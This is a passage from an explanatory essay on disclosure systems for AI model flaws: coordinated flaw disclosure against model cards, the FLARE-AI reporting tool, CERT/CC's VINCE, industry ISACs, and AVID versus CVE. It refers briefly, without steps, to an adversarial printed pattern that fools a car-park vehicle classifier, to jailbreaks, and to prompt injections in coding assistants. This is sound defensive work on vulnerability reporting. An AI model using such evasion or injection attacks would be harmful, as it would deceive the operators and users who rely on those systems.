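| What could become public about the pattern | A vulnerability note, perhaps a CVE ID | Nothing, unless MITRE also adds a case study | The report and its test results, if the model is in scope | Probably nothing until someone uses it |

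### Letting the model card decide

Cattell and colleagues propose coordinated flaw disclosure, a process for judging each report against the developer's model card, as the panel did with OLMo. The card would also list known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. In one of their examples, the developer of a malware classifier promises that it will miss no more than 10% of malicious files for customers with more than 100 machines. A finder could then try to show that the promise was false.

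The finder would submit examples with the model's outputs, and the developer would check whether they supported the claim and contradicted the model card. If the developer refused the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel. The developer could show the panel data it didn't want the finder to see, for instance to prove that the finder had picked unusual examples. A successful report would get an identifier in a new list modelled on CVE.

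An independent panel would have no stake in the answer, unlike a CNA that also makes the product, but the developer would still write the card. Cattell and colleagues' sample exclusions include a warning that an image model has a known weakness to certain adversarial examples and should not be used for sensitive applications. The maker of the car-park model could copy that warning and use it to reject the tester's report. Buyers would at least have a clear warning, but they would not learn that this particular pattern works.

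The proposal partly addresses such exclusions with a "common use" clause. If many customers use a general-purpose model for something its card doesn't cover, the clause would bring that use into scope, so the developer couldn't disown it. The clause wouldn't help with the car-park model, whose card already covers the use and excludes only the attack.

Cattell and colleagues also want a system that automatically saves the examples from accepted reports and tests them again on later versions of the model. This would show when a repair to a hosted model had stopped working. But they also suggest adding the examples to the training data. A model trained on the tester's 20 photographs may get all of them right and still fail on new ones. The panel would need to keep some photographs out of the training data, or ask the tester for new ones each time.

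### Sending one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI would leave existing organisations to judge flaws and make those organisations easier to reach. A finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse. For the printed pattern the answers would be no, yes and no, so FLARE-AI would treat it as a vulnerability. The finder then sees only the relevant fields, six of them required, and can download the finished report or choose who should receive it.

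This would save the most work in reporting a jailbreak that affects many companies. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report such a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. It would save less work for the printed pattern, which affects one maker. A small company that sells car-park software is also unlikely to be on FLARE-AI's list of recipients.

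One recipient is VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC staff would review a report from FLARE-AI and contact the affected developers if it warranted disclosure. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI incident team at the same institute and advised the project, says the staff can also issue CVE IDs and vulnerability notes. A report could therefore lead to a CVE record even if the finder had never heard of CERT/CC. McIlvenny thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported for lack of such a path.

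CISA, which sponsors VINCE, planned to open its own successor to the platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026 and to require it for all vulnerability reports to CISA after 17 November. The CERT Coordination Center still takes reports through VINCE, but a finder who wants CISA to act has to use VINCE-NT, unless FLARE-AI connects to both.

Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. They gave no figures for reports sent or flaws fixed, and left the effect on reporting rates to future research. Making reports easier to send could also worsen the shortage of reviewers. Security researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues warned that near-identical reports, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood the system. They suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. Even a correctly addressed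 report can get only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper found with xAI.

### Sharing among members

An information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a group whose members, usually companies in one industry, warn each other about attacks. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, a Commerce Department centre for AI standards and the White House's cyber office were supposed to set it up. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

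IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres rather than creating one for AI. It has an obvious interest in that position, but hospitals and banks already know whom to call, and a hospital whose scan-reading model has been fooled may have more useful information for other hospitals than for chatbot makers. CISA also has a voluntary process for partners to share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with one another, described in its *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025).

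In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes NVIDIA, announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The US government has also promoted Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown, though the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. Help with choosing patches would be of little use to someone whose model has no patch.

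A members-only centre could handle some weaknesses that no public list will accept, such as the painted truck. The contractor could warn other makers of vehicle-labelling systems through the centre, provided its customer agreed. But outside researchers and small operators would probably never see the warning, and nobody outside the centre could count how often models fail this way.

Confidentiality also doesn't remove every reason to keep quiet. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, says in the group's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* that legal exposure keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents. A new government council for such discussions lacks the liability protections of the one it replaced.

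### A separate database or a larger CVE list

The main argument for a separate system is that model weaknesses need different records. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a dedicated repository because people have to examine a model's data and behaviour as well as its code. Cattell and colleagues add that CVE applies one definition to every product, while the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and intended in another. For example, a company that sells a finished chatbot has promised more than a company that releases a bare model for others to build on.

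Some of the evidence for this position is out of date. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues wrote that the CVE list included only two machine-learning vulnerabilities, and Longpre and colleagues repeated the figure in 2026. By then the list also included the prompt injections in Copilot, GitLab and Windsurf. CVE can evidently include attacks on AI applications, but it has covered evasion and poisoning much less, so the argument for a separate system is stronger for those attacks.

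The argument for extending CVE is mostly practical. Security teams already have scanners that look up CVE IDs, and CERT/CC already knows how to bring several competing companies into one disclosure. Both groups would have to change their habits to use a new database. Cattell and colleagues note that the standard product names, weakness types and severity scores used with CVE date from the mid-2000s, years after the list itself. They take this as a sign that AI can get standard categories too, but it is equally a reason not to abandon CVE just because its records describe models poorly today.

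AVID's experience is another reason not to expect too much from a new database. AVID was independent of the CVE rules and could choose its own definition of a vulnerability, but it still did not produce a public record of evasion. It stopped publishing vulnerabilities because people disagreed about the definition. It grew fastest by copying CVE records and running scanners, and it has moved away from the narrow classifiers that CVE also neglects.

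The two approaches could work together for a model that anyone can download. An AVID report could be the public source that a CVE record must cite. The car park operator's scanner would find the CVE ID, and the operator could follow the link to see that the pattern had worked on 18 of 20 trucks. After the maker retrained the model, another tester could add a second measurement using new photographs. A CNA would still have to agree that the pattern was a vulnerability, and AVID would have to accept a report on a model that only processes images of cars and trucks.
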